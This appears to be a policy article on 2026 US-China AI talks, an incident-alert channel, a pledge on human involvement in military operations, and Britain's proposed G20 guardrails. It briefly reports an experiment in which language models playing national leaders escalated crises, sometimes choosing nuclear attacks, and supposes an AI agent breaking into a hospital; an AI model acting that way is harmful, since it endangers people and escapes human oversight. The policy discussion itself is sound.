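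China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of trade negotiations, China's commerce ministry said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The United States calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the working groups could help stop problems from escalating.

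Trump was less enthusiastic than his officials. The Straits Times reports that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Within a week of the summit, he had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced the voluntary accord with American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

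On 10 November, Bessent said that he expected the two governments to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and that they would alert each other directly to serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

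The channel depends on companies, although none has a formal role in it. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital, OpenAI or Anthropic might know first, and the US government could not warn Beijing until the company reported the break-in. Many break-ins would fall outside California's reporting requirement, so Washington would need a federal requirement with a short deadline for the channel to work properly. Chinese officials could order their companies to report incidents, but might then prefer to keep embarrassing ones secret.

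Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. In 2024, Biden and Xi had made the narrower promise that humans would control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

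There are good reasons for such a pledge. Fujimoto and Benz describe an experiment in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, and most occasionally chose violent or even nuclear attacks. But as Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how the pledge will work. The word "major" also leaves a lot out. A drone that chose and killed one soldier by itself might not break the pledge, but it would have broken the stricter terms that Anthropic had earlier refused to drop for the Pentagon.

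### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 in 2027 and wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September that governments should make the biggest decisions about AI and not leave them to technology companies, Koopman reported in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (2026). On 30 November he warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

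- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The second and third guardrails would put new demands on companies, but Britain has so far only asked them to cooperate. Burnham has spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, called on companies to be transparent, and offered them evaluations by the AI Security Institute. The institute will publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Its proposals have a good chance of being taken seriously, because it has tested more frontier models than most governments have and companies already give it access voluntarily.

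Burnham wants an international agreement before Britain passes its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A common standard would save companies from following different rules in every country. But Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Britain could already require one of the leading developers to report incidents and admit inspectors. Other G20 members could then see how the rules worked before deciding whether to adopt them. The cybersecurity bill now before Parliament would require essential services and data centres to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but that duty falls mainly on victims and would not necessarily make a developer report an attack by its own agent.

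Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both the United States and China to support its plan. The G20 is a sensible place to seek their support because both are members, as are the European Union and India. G20 agreements are not legally binding, but they can lead to lasting institutions such as the Financial Stability Board. Britain chaired the 2009 London summit that created the board, after the collapse of several large banks had already persuaded governments to act.
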